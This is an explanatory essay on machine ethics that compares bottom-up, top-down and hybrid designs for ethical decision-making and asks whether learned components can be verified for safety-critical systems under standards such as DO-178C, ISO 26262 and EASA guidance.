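# Bottom-up ethical learning in critical systems, and whether hybrid designs avoid the verification problem

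## What are the bottom-up, top-down and hybrid approaches to machine ethics?

Machine ethics draws on computer science and moral philosophy to try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. Unlike computer ethics, which studies what people do with computers, it is concerned with what the machines themselves do. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) used driverless trains to argue for the field. Such a train might run out of control towards a fork, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other. The trains of 2006 could not rank these outcomes as better or worse. Careful engineering alone might not solve this, because hundreds of engineers contribute to a modern machine and often no single person can foresee how the whole will respond to something new.

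In the top-down approach, researchers specify morality beforehand, as rules or as a theory that a program applies. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns it from examples, rewards or feedback. Hybrid designs combine the two. The choice matters most for critical systems, which can kill or injure people. A group of philosophers and engineers argued in 2017 that bottom-up learning is probably unsuitable for these systems because nobody can verify what the machine has learned.

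### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its design already takes care of some ethical matter, usually safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that must hand out the right amount and a cockpit device that warns pilots when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent identifies the ethically relevant facts in many different situations and works out from them what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

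Machine ethics is mostly about explicit ethical agents, which act, in Moor's phrase, "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A cash machine, by contrast, pays out the correct amount because its programmers got the arithmetic right, but it has no representation of honesty.

Moor's definition doesn't tie explicit agents to written rules. He thought old-fashioned programming might be the best route, but he allowed that a machine might get its ethical knowledge from simulated evolution or from training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) defines the category more narrowly, calling an agent explicit if normative premises can be found directly in its programming or reasoning. A network trained on thousands of moral verdicts fits that description badly because, although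 it was trained only on ethics, people who inspect it will find weights rather than premises.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that because explicit agents are not full moral agents, the developer or deployer must ensure that the machine's reasoning is ethical, and so needs a way to check it.

### One refusal, three robots

Tolmeijer and colleagues credit the first broad classification of such machines to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005), which separated top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, defines a top-down design as one in which a comprehensive ethical theory, such as the golden rule or utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences), governs how the whole system evaluates an action.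 He defines a bottom-up design as one in which the machine learns, develops or evolves its sensitivity to moral considerations and discovers the moral goal, if there is one, along the way.

An article in Yale Scientific on Wallach's work uses the example of a robot that looks after elderly people and a patient who refuses to take her medicine. We can extend the example by asking whether the robot should report her refusal to a nurse. Reporting it would protect her health but bypass an adult's decision to refuse the medicine.

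With a top-down robot, the designers decide in advance what it should do when a patient refuses a dose. They might have it call the nurse if missing the dose could do serious harm within a day, and otherwise remind the patient once, record the refusal and do nothing more. If the robot has few options, designers can plausibly anticipate every situation. The hard part is defining "serious harm" and resolving conflicts between the duty to respect the patient's wishes and the duty to protect her. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a program may never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch for the sake of other goals. If the patient's wish is a hard constraint, the robot never reports against it, but if it is a soft one, somebody has to supply a formula for how much harm outweighs it. Broader theories that weigh consequences add another difficulty, because the consequences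 of an action have no natural end and no program can add them all up.

A bottom-up robot learns when to report a refusal from examples instead of following a written rule. The designers collect, say, a thousand past refusals, each with the drug, the patient's state of mind and the number of earlier refusals, and ask experienced nurses to mark each case "report" or "do not report". A training procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network until its answers match the nurses' on most of the cases, and the robot then applies the network to refusals that no nurse has judged. This spares the designers from defining serious harm, but leaves them no written rule to inspect. If nearly all the "report" cases happened to involve heart drugs, the network may have learned to react to heart drugs instead of danger, and could score about the same on those thousand cases either way. Allen and colleagues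 note that bringing up children does not reliably produce moral adults, so it is fair to ask how reliable the equivalent would be for machines.

A hybrid robot keeps part of the written rule and learns the rest. A network might estimate from medical records how much harm a missed dose would do, and the rule would compare that estimate with a threshold the hospital's ethics committee had chosen.

Machines can also learn ethics from sources other than judged cases. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and learns to act in the way that earns the most reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that researchers most often put the ethics into the reward; their examples include a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts counts as wrong. In inverse reinforcement learning,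 an expert demonstrates good behaviour and the machine infers the reward behind it. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have people compare or rate answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones.

### Several meanings of "hybrid"

"Hybrid" has never had one fixed meaning. Wallach and Allen, in *Merging Top‐Down and Bottom‐Up* (2009), a chapter of their book *Moral Machines*, applied it to virtues. People can describe a virtue explicitly, but acquiring it as a character trait seems to be bottom-up, so they looked at neural networks as a means of training robots to tell right from wrong. Colin Allen, in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), described a mixture spread over time. An agent can ask some questions, often only a few, before it acts, and must return to them afterwards so that its response is better calibrated next time.

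Dennis and Fisher use "hybrid" for systems that learn some of the information an ethical theory needs, such as the utilities (numerical values) of outcomes, and then apply the theory top-down. They also include systems that learn an explicit set of rules. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, concede that whether a system is "bottom-up" or "hybrid" can depend on who classifies it.

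An inspector can learn very little from the label alone. If a care robot applies a rule to a learned harm estimate, the inspector can read the rule but cannot interpret the estimate. If the robot has learned a rule and printed it out, the inspector can read the whole rule. A robot that recalibrates its reactions after every incident may behave differently a month after the inspector approved it.

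### Specification, verification and validation

"Checking that it works" covers several activities that engineers keep apart. The program in a pedestrian crossing is enough to show the differences. Suppose it follows five rules:

- A press of the button stores a request.
- If the car light is green and there is a request, the car light turns amber and then red.
- If the car light is red, the walk sign is off and there is a request, the program lights the walk sign and clears the request.
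- When the walking time runs out, the walk sign goes off.
- If the car light is red, the walk sign is off and there is no request, the car light turns green.

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. For the crossing, it might be that the walk sign is never on unless the car light is red. Verification means establishing that the system meets its specification. Testing the crossing by hand covers only the sequences of button presses that the tester tries. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case that a model of the system allows. Dennis and Fisher describe two routes to such a proof. One deduces the required property from a logical description of the system. The other, model checking, uses a program to search through all the executions that a model of the system allows. Logicians write the result as M ⊨ φ, meaning that the model M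 satisfies the property φ.

The crossing gives a model checker very little to do. The car light has three colours, the walk sign is on or off, and there is or isn't a request, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The checker starts from a green car light, no walk sign and no request, and follows every move that the rules permit, with a button press possible at any moment. It reaches seven of the twelve combinations. In none of them is the walk sign on while the car light shows green or amber, so the specification holds for every sequence of presses, however long. (It holds in the model, that is. A dead bulb in the red lamp is not in the model.)

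If somebody presses the button at this crossing every time the walk sign is on, a new request is waiting when the sign goes off, so the sign comes on again and the cars never move. The program still meets its specification, but nobody wants a crossing like that. Checking whether the specification and the finished system are what people need is called validation. If the specification also required that waiting cars eventually get a green light, the checker could find the loop and report it as a violation, but a person has to think of that requirement first.

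The same gap exists in ethical programs. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger. Its program ranks possible tasks by Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws, which require a robot, in order of priority, to keep humans from harm, obey them, and protect itself. A model checker examined every combination of rankings for two and for three tasks, and confirmed that the program picked a task that violated the third law only when every alternative violated the first or the second. This verified the program against Asimov's laws but did not validate the laws themselves, which the researchers had adopted as a test code "despite their obvious shortcomings".

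### Critical systems and three places to put the learning

A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable damage. Examples include railway signals, flight controls and infusion pumps. Whether a system is critical depends more on its use than on its technology. An image-recognising network is harmless when it sorts holiday photographs but critical when a car uses it to detect pedestrians. The care robot becomes critical once the staff rely on it to report refused insulin.

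Dennis and Fisher observe that top-down systems are generally easier to verify than bottom-up ones, because engineers have long proved properties of programs that manipulate explicit symbols, as the crossing's program does. Hybrids appeal for critical uses because, if the learning stays within one part of the machine or produces something people can read, engineers may be able to verify the rest by proof.

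One design confines learning to perception, the part that turns sensor data into a description of the situation. In the care robot, a network processes video and sound and outputs a statement such as "the patient has refused the eight o'clock insulin". A rule-based decision-maker uses that description to choose the action. Engineers can model-check the decision-maker much as they would the crossing, but they get a conditional guarantee, a proof that holds only if stated assumptions are true. They can prove that the robot reports every dangerous refusal that perception recognises as a refusal. The proof may not cover a patient who hides a tablet under her tongue, because perception may miss the refusal.

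Designers can also let a learned component choose actions and have a run-time monitor check each proposed action, blocking or replacing any that are forbidden. The network might then manage the conversation and reminders in whatever way it has learned, but if it proposes to do nothing when the patient refuses insulin, the monitor calls the nurse. The proof covers the monitor, which can be a far smaller program than the network. Someone must still specify in advance which actions are forbidden, and the monitor needs correct facts about the patient as much as the network does.

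In the remaining design, a program learns a short written rule that reproduces the nurses' thousand verdicts, such as "report if the harm is serious and the patient seems confused". People can read the rule and amend it before the robot enters service. Dennis and Fisher hold that existing verification techniques apply to hybrids of this kind. A model checker could confirm that the robot follows the rule, but a nurse would have to read the rule to notice that a clear-headed patient who refuses her insulin goes unreported.

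## Why are bottom-up approaches said to be unsuitable for critical systems?

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) examines how to make sure that a machine does what is right once society has settled what that is. It leaves aside which moral theory the machine should follow. Nine philosophers and engineers wrote the paper after a week-long seminar. It covers specification, verification, transparency and deliberate misuse, and makes the case against bottom-up learning in critical systems in one short paragraph.

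### Two wordings of the claim

The paper gives different reasons in its two versions. In the first, from March 2017, the authors write that it is hard to certify that a bottom-up system meets any requirement one might impose, and that all machine learning has this problem. They mention one remedy, the ethical Turing test, in which a system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas and the system passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. They don't think the test removes the uncertainty, which they say is "likely to mean bottom-up approaches are unsuitable for implementation in critical systems".

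The revised version objects to "soft AI methods" because they are black boxes, meaning people can observe what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. It also gives a reason to doubt that explanations will help: a program may give separate weights to a million features, and any explanation short enough to read will name only a few of them. The paper compares this to telling a small child that babies come from a shop.

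Both versions say "likely", and both add that the problem remains when only low-level sub-systems come from learning.

The change of reason matters because uncertainty and opacity can come apart. Suppose a network decides whether to report a patient's refusal from ten yes-or-no facts about her. It can receive only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different inputs, so the hospital could run it on every one and compare each answer with what it requires. Nobody would know why the network answers as it does, but nobody would be uncertain about whether it meets the requirement either. The first version's reason gives no ground for rejecting this network, while the second's does, since it is still a black box. (The method doesn't stretch far. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms.)

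The two targets, bottom-up systems and "soft AI", also differ. The first version's example of a bottom-up system is a program that learns a rule for choosing between actions from pairs in which one action is marked as more ethical. People can read the rule, so the program is bottom-up without being a black box. The term "soft AI" excludes this program but may include other systems that people can inspect. The first version's definition of soft computing covers probabilistic reasoning, and experts can write a table of probabilities by hand that anyone can check.

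A more defensible claim would be that learned components nobody can read are unsuitable to the extent that nobody can show they meet their requirements. This takes its reason from the first version and its target from the second.

### The argument in steps

Neither version lays the argument out formally, but it seems to need three premises:

1. People should put a critical system into service only if they have evidence that it meets its requirements.
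2. A learned component does not yield that evidence.
3. The ethical behaviour of the whole system depends on every component between the sensors and the action.

In the first case, the decision-maker itself is learned, like the care robot trained on nurses' verdicts. By premise 2, nobody has evidence that its choices meet the requirements. Those choices are the behaviour in question, so by premise 1 the robot should stay out of service, a conclusion that depends very little on premise 3.

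If people wrote the robot's decision-maker and only its perception is learned, premise 2 applies only to the perception. Premise 3 is needed to extend the doubt to the robot's behaviour, and premise 1 then rules out this robot too. Someone who denies premise 3 could therefore accept the conclusion about learned ethics but reject the one about learned perception.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough. Charisi and colleagues are more permissive about this than their conclusion suggests. They call aircraft autopilots the gold standard and say these are measured by accidents per mile flown, which is a statistic rather than a proof. They also suggest that a "statistical envelope" around a large set of test cases could express what a system has to do. They would let the regulator, manufacturer or user decide how much checking is enough, as long as the extent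 of the checking is clear. A learned component could in principle meet any of these standards. The argument excludes it only if "evidence" means something stronger, and whether it does depends on each industry's certification rules.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) supports premise 2 with a reason that doesn't depend on opacity. Training towards a statistical objective can strongly discourage a bad action and still leave some chance that it happens, whereas a formal invariant requires that the system, as modelled, never reach a certain condition. Training is therefore not itself a proof, but engineers may still be able to learn something about the component afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables by sonar. Engineers carried out verification on the neural networks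 that divide its sonar data into meaningful regions. So premise 2 is false if it means "never". It is much more plausible as a claim about what is usually feasible, and the word "likely" in the 2017 paper suits that reading.

Premise 3 is right about the ordinary case. If the care robot's perception misses one dangerous refusal in fifty, that refusal goes unreported, however good the rules are. Drechsler and Plump give an example in which the input itself involves a moral judgement. Their program ranks actions by which ethical properties they violate, and it ranks an assistant that presents the facts above one that uses misleading emotional pressure. But it relies on another part of the system to label the pressure as manipulation. If that part gets the label wrong, the result is bad even though the program reasons correctly.

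Even so, "every component" is too strong. If the insulin drawer had an ordinary switch, the robot could call a nurse when nobody had opened the drawer by nine o'clock. The nurse would then learn of some of the refusals that the cameras miss. The system's behaviour would depend less on the cameras, and engineers could examine the switch without examining any network. The second conclusion holds only if an unverified component can cause a serious failure that nothing else would catch. That's often true, but somebody has to show it for each design.

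### Does "bottom-up" change its meaning?

The paper's terminology makes it harder to see which machines the argument covers. The paper first distinguishes two ways to get ethical behaviour, calling implementing moral agency "top-down" and constraining unethical behaviour "bottom-up". Later, the first version says that the bottom-up system is the one that becomes a moral agent, if only in the narrowest sense. The discussion of the merits of bottom-up design opens with a household robot's vision system, which picks out walls, tables and books because such information is useful for many tasks. This example doesn't involve ethics; "bottom-up" here has its engineering sense of starting from the data instead of from the overall task, and a vision program written entirely by hand could qualify.

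So the meaning of "bottom-up" does shift from learned ethics to any component that engineers build from data. This isn't quite a fallacy, because the paper treats the two questions separately. It first discusses how a system could acquire ethical principles bottom-up, and then how components designed bottom-up affect the ethics of the whole system even when the principles come from elsewhere. Premise 3 answers the second question.

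The slide weakens premise 2 more, because the evidence for the two kinds of component is so different. Whether a patient swallowed her tablet is a matter of fact, so testers can film a few thousand doses, have people label the films, and count the errors. But two experienced nurses may disagree about whether the robot should have reported her, so an error count depends on whose answers the testers take as correct. It is hard to certify that either component meets its requirements, but for learned ethics part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed on the requirements, and an argument that relies on that difficulty doesn't apply to vision.

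It is also not clear how broadly the claim is meant to apply. Directly after the example of the household robot, the paper states that most real-world AI systems will be partly bottom-up, "at least on the lower sensory-motor level". If learned parts at that level make a system unsuitable for critical use, then so are driverless cars and nearly every other autonomous machine that could hurt someone. But the paper treats driverless cars as the forefront of a generation of machines that will operate as part of society, and discusses how to build them well.

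The wording allows a weaker reading. The claim is that the "fundamental problem occurs" whether the ethical system or only a sub-system is bottom-up, which doesn't mean that the problem is equally bad in both cases or that it always disqualifies the machine. On this reading, the second conclusion is a warning rather than a ban, and it is correct that a designer who moves the learning down to the sensors still has to account for it.

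### Are the paper's hybrids consistent with its argument?

In the first version, the section right after the claim is about combining the two approaches. Charisi and colleagues knew of no implemented hybrid ethical reasoner, but they sketched three ways to build one.

One hybrid design divides decisions by the principle at stake. A pre-programmed policy would handle decisions that might involve a human death, and preferences learned from the owner would handle violations of autonomy. This keeps learning away from the gravest decisions only if the robot identifies them correctly. A patient who refuses insulin raises both issues, so the robot has to classify the case, and if it makes a mistake, the learned preferences could decide a matter of life and death. It is also not obvious that decisions about autonomy need less checking. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*,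 Dennis and Fisher (2018) argue that people should expect high standards of verification for any "ethically critical" system, meaning one that could seriously damage something a community counts as a moral value.

Another approach is to divide by context, using learned ethics by default and written rules in certain situations chosen in advance. This seems backwards for a critical system, because the default would govern all the situations that nobody foresaw. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a learned system may not extrapolate reliably to cases its training data did not reflect. Written rules don't cover those cases either, but a designer could have the system call a human by default.

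In the last proposal, the system learns to recognise the ethical implications of its actions and then applies a written theory to them. This is almost exactly the arrangement the second conclusion is about, in which a learned sub-system supplies facts to a top-down decision-maker. The paper's main example of a top-down system is already close to this, since it relies on outside sources to identify which of its possible actions infringe which principles.

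If the claim about low-level sub-systems is a ban, it rules out all three proposals for critical use, including the one designed for decisions about human death. The proposals are consistent with the claim if it is a warning, because each one limits what the learned part can do. In that case, the paper needs to explain how much remaining uncertainty is acceptable in a critical system, but it says only that the people involved may decide.

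Other hybrids achieve even less. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) recommends combining moral principles with reinforcement learning, for instance by building the reward from a moral framework. People write the principle in that case, but the machine still learns how to act on it, so the argument's first conclusion applies in full.

### Milder, harsher and opposing views

Two of the nine authors, Dennis and Fisher, later put the point more mildly, writing in 2024 that formal verification of purely bottom-up systems "may currently be beyond our capabilities". "Currently" limits the claim to today's tools, and they do not go on to call such systems unsuitable. The difficulty, they say, is that verifying data-driven learning gives probabilistic results that rest on quite strong assumptions about probabilities. They add that testing remains available, so it is still worth working out which properties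 an ethical machine should have. They also imagine a machine that learns its users' values, records them as explicit symbols, and rechecks itself against standard scenarios whenever those values change, raising a flag if the users' preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics.

The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved in 2026. Learned methods are often harder to verify than symbolic ones, but they typically scale better. A designer who gives up learning for the sake of verification may therefore also give up some of the capability the machine was built to provide.

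Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, state the claim more strongly than the 2017 paper did. Because bottom-up systems have no built-in account of ethical behaviour, they say, it is "impossible to ensure that the behaviour learned is ethical". Without a statement of what counts as right, there is nothing to check the behaviour against, even if the system is not a black box. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues similarly object that learning from observation may align a machine with human habits without making it ethical.

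"Impossible" is too strong, though, because a hospital can require its robot to report every refusal of insulin and can test whether it does, regardless of how the robot acquired its behaviour. The robot that Ramanayake and Nallur built is a hybrid in which, unusually, knowledge gathered from cases can overrule written rules. It may break its rules about reporting missed medicine when a store of cases judged by an experienced carer supports doing so and the action fits the character its designers have set. In its favour, the robot logs which cases influenced each decision, so people can trace an exception back to its source.

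*A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* agrees that purely bottom-up systems are opaque and offer no assurance that they will follow important principles, even where those clearly apply. It denies that this objection rules out machine learning at lower levels of a system. It proposes that written rules make the moral decisions and that machine learning only calculate the quantities the rules require, which it says reduces opacity "to a justifiable level". This conflicts with premise 1 of the 2017 argument, because a justifiable level of opacity is acceptable only if critical systems may run on incomplete evidence. The choice of quantities also matters, since a learned estimate of how much harm a missed dose will do can settle the decision almost by itself.

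Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks*, argue against premise 1. They ask whether a system based on statistical learning could ever allow a proof that nothing morally wrong will happen. Their answer is to hold the machine to the standard that applies to human agents, rather than require that it always behave ethically. Hospitals, for example, employ nurses without proof that they will never do wrong.

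Employers do not hire people without evidence, however. Charisi and colleagues point out that people in responsible positions have to show their understanding and skill in examinations, sometimes repeatedly. An examination covers only a small sample of the situations a nurse will meet, and it works partly because examiners know a good deal about how people who pass are likely to behave in other situations. A nurse who correctly reports forty refusals of insulin is unlikely to ignore the next one because of an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's hat. The revised version of the 2017 paper notes that people more or less share the same "hardware" and reasoning capabilities, while machines can work in many different ways. A network could pass the nurse's examination and still be influenced by the irrelevant detail, so the same score is weaker evidence about the network than about the nurse.

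## What must the makers of a critical system show before it may operate?

Regulators expect the makers of an autopilot or a steering system to provide evidence that starts with the accidents the machine could cause and works down to individual lines of code. The makers can't rely on an examination, as a nurse can. Engineers settled most of this process before anyone wanted to use neural networks in aircraft.

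### From hazards to integrity levels

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people, and several industries have written their own versions of it. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing the ways the machine could hurt somebody and estimating how badly and how often. They then give each safety function an integrity level, which sets how dependable it has to be. For a function that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours on average, and level 4, the highest, requires fewer than one in 100 million.

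Aviation has stricter limits. In a fly-by-wire airliner, computers carry the pilots' commands to the rudder and other control surfaces, so the aircraft would probably crash if all the computers stopped. Regulators class this as a catastrophic failure. It must happen less than once in a billion flight hours on average, and no single fault may cause it. The class of failure determines the software's level under DO-178C, a standard the American body RTCA issued in 2011.

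| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted average rate per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | below 10⁻⁹ | A | every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | below 10⁻⁷ | B | every statement and every decision |
| Major | below 10⁻⁵ | C | every statement |
| Minor | below 10⁻³ | D | no set coverage of the code |
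| None | no limit | E | nothing |

ISO 26262 requires engineers to score each hazard in a car. Electric power steering, for example, might turn the wheel by itself at motorway speed. The injuries could be fatal (severity 3 out of 3), cars spend much of their time at such speeds (exposure 4 out of 4), and few drivers could correct the swerve (controllability 3 out of 3, the worst score). These scores give the highest automotive level, ASIL D. If any one score were a point lower, the level would be C. At level D, random hardware faults must cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours.

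None of these rates applies to software. Chips wear out at a rate their makers can estimate, but a program that contains a mistake repeats it whenever the triggering input arrives. DO-178C therefore assigns software a level, which fixes how thoroughly the developers must work, and expressly attaches no failure rate to it. The accident rate that Charisi and colleagues cite for autopilots comes from systems already in service, whereas regulators must decide whether to approve a system before it has a service record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) takes aviation as proof that complex systems can have verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds. Those thresholds apply to the aircraft's functions, while the code has only a level and records of the work done to meet it. A critic who demands a proven failure rate from a neural network is asking for more than regulators ask of an ordinary autopilot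 program.

### From a requirement to a line of code

Developers start from a record of what the whole system has to do. They derive the software requirements from it and refine them until a programmer could write the code without further information. They then write the code and test it against the requirements. At every stage they record which item came from which, so that a reviewer can confirm that each requirement led to code and to a test. The reviewer can also trace the links backwards to find code that serves no requirement. Such code may do something nobody asked for, so the developers have to justify it or remove it.

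Suppose the care robot had to pass this process with a hand-written rule: call the nurse if the patient has refused a dose and either the drug is insulin or she seems confused. At Level A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four of the eight possible cases are enough:

- She refuses insulin and is not confused: call.
- She accepts insulin and is not confused: don't call.
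- She refuses another drug and is not confused: don't call.
- She refuses another drug and is confused: call.

If a programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the code would fail the first case. The tests are informative because each condition in the code corresponds to a condition in the requirement.

### Where a trained network breaks the process

A network that has learned from the nurses' verdicts could replace the rule. It might take ten facts about the patient, pass them through fifty units and produce one score. Such a network would have 601 adjustable numbers (550 in the first layer and 51 in the second) and perhaps twenty lines of code, which only multiply, add and compare.

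The links between requirements and code are lost first. The twenty lines are required to compute the network, but they would work just as well for recognising handwriting. Whether the nurse gets a call depends on the 601 numbers, and there is no requirement that the 217th be 0.38. DO-178C allows data files that change how a program behaves, but developers have to check the values against requirements, as they could with a table of maximum doses. Nor can a reviewer trace a weight back to a requirement to find out whether it serves a purpose or adds unwanted behaviour.

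Code coverage then means little. Processing a single patient's record runs nearly every line of the code. If someone replaced the 601 numbers with a set that made the system never call the nurse, the same record would run the same lines and coverage would be just as high. Tests against the requirement would catch such an obvious change, but they might miss a set of numbers that fails only for confused patients on two particular drugs. The coverage report, which is meant to show what the testers have missed, would not reveal that gap.

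The requirement itself, "Report dangerous refusals", is too vague to test. The thousand judged cases supply the detail, so they act as part of the specification, and by the usual standards they are a poor one. Under DO-178C, requirements must be accurate, consistent and verifiable. If two nurses marked nearly identical refusals differently, the specification is inconsistent. If none of the cases involves a patient with dementia, it has an undocumented gap. Reviewing what the robot should do therefore requires reviewing the data and how the developers collected them.

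Regulators and standards bodies agree that the usual methods of assuring software do not carry over reliably to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a report by the engineering association SAE International, set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI in safety-critical aircraft systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026 that requirements may not flow down to learned behaviour as they do to conventional software, and that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

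This supports the 2017 paper's argument better than the complaint about black boxes does. But it shows only that one kind of evidence is missing, and each sector has been deciding what other evidence it will accept.

### Aviation limits learning by criticality

*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes learning assurance as EASA's equivalent of the development assurance that applies to traditional software. Developers first define the conditions in which the AI component will work. For a camera that finds runways, these might be ranges of distance, approach angle, light and visibility. Developers then have to show that their data represent all those conditions and that the trained model stays accurate and stable across them, including at their limits.

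EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps anywhere in this domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Four quantities with ten ranges each make 10,000 boxes, which is manageable, but ten quantities make ten billion, most of which will contain no data. For a nurse's judgement, it isn't even clear which quantities to divide.

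The guidance is not yet binding. EASA's second concept paper, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). In November 2025 the agency proposed rules on trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), and a second proposal is to connect them to existing aviation law. In Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it will initially restrict how critical an AI system may be and will not allow systems to keep learning in service. Developers can retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a documented change. This would exclude the machine that Dennis and Fisher imagined, which learns its users' values during use, unless it learned only between approved versions.

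A blog on drone regulation, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, gives more detail about what the proposed rules leave out, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and "hybrid AI" with a high safety impact. Waller explains in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* that EASA uses "hybrid" for any mixture of machine learning with logic- and knowledge-based AI. If the blog is right, a network that feeds a logical reasoner faces a tighter limit than a network alone, even though people recommend the combination because it is easier to verify.

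The reason may be timing. Guidance on symbolic AI came only with the third concept paper, which EASA (2026) released as a proposal in June. The proposal also adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August 2026.

Not everyone in aviation accepts a limit that depends on severity. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. That is close to the position in the 2017 paper. EASA instead wants the evidence to be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

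The industry standard for showing compliance is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, is writing it under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. The target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026, and according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft on 2 October. The committee's analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

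Developers have fitted some learned components into the conventional process. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that this has worked up to Level C for selected applications, such as a network that reads runway signs. They say standard verification methods are insufficient at higher levels.

Christensen and colleagues show one way past that limit. Engineers had computed a table of the best advice to give pilots in possible encounters between two aircraft, but even a heavily reduced version of the horizontal part takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can store most of the table in far less space, with some mistakes. Christensen and colleagues checked trained networks against every entry in simplified open-source versions of the table, and put the correct advice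 for the entries the networks got wrong in a small correction table. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right. The program checks the correction table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. The result matches the original at every point of the grid, but the comparison doesn't cover situations between those points.

This works because the engineers already had a complete specification. The table gives the required answer for each entry, so nobody needs to understand the network's weights. The hospital could verify the care robot in the same way, since it has only 1,024 possible inputs, but once the hospital had decided the right answer for every input, it could just store those answers.

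### Cars and the safety case

Car makers have more latitude. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 to vehicles that contain AI. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors and insufficient performance in AI components, and relies on the maker to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, bases the whole assessment on a similar argument, called a safety case. The makers state a claim, break it down into smaller claims, and attach evidence to each. For a pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car's risk of hitting somebody is acceptably low. The smaller claims would cover how often the camera misses people at night, whether the radar misses the same people, and what the car does when the two disagree. The standard lists many hazards and pitfalls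 that the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for the car's performance.

Neither document bars learned components or confines them to minor functions. The makers may retrain the network after release, but they must then show that the argument still holds for the new version. This would be very hard if the network kept changing on the road, because the evidence would describe an earlier version. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety rather than ethics, and UL 4600 sets no acceptance criteria for the ethics of a vehicle's behaviour.

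Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil installations since the early 1990s. Safety cases suit learned components because they can combine test results, partial proofs and backup systems. They also depend heavily on the people who write and read them. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had left about 40% of the hazards open. Assuming safety is even more tempting with a learned component, because a high score on a large test set looks conclusive.

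### General functional safety

For industries without their own rules, IEC 61508 lists the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards, so a developer who wants to use it has to justify the choice. In January 2024, ISO and IEC published a longer treatment, *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469). It covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled machines.

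TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. For the first, engineers can apply existing safety standards. For the second, those standards can't be fully applied, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and find other methods to achieve them. For the third, no known methods are enough. Under the 2017 claim, all learned components would fall into the third class, but the aircraft network with its correction table is a good candidate for the second.

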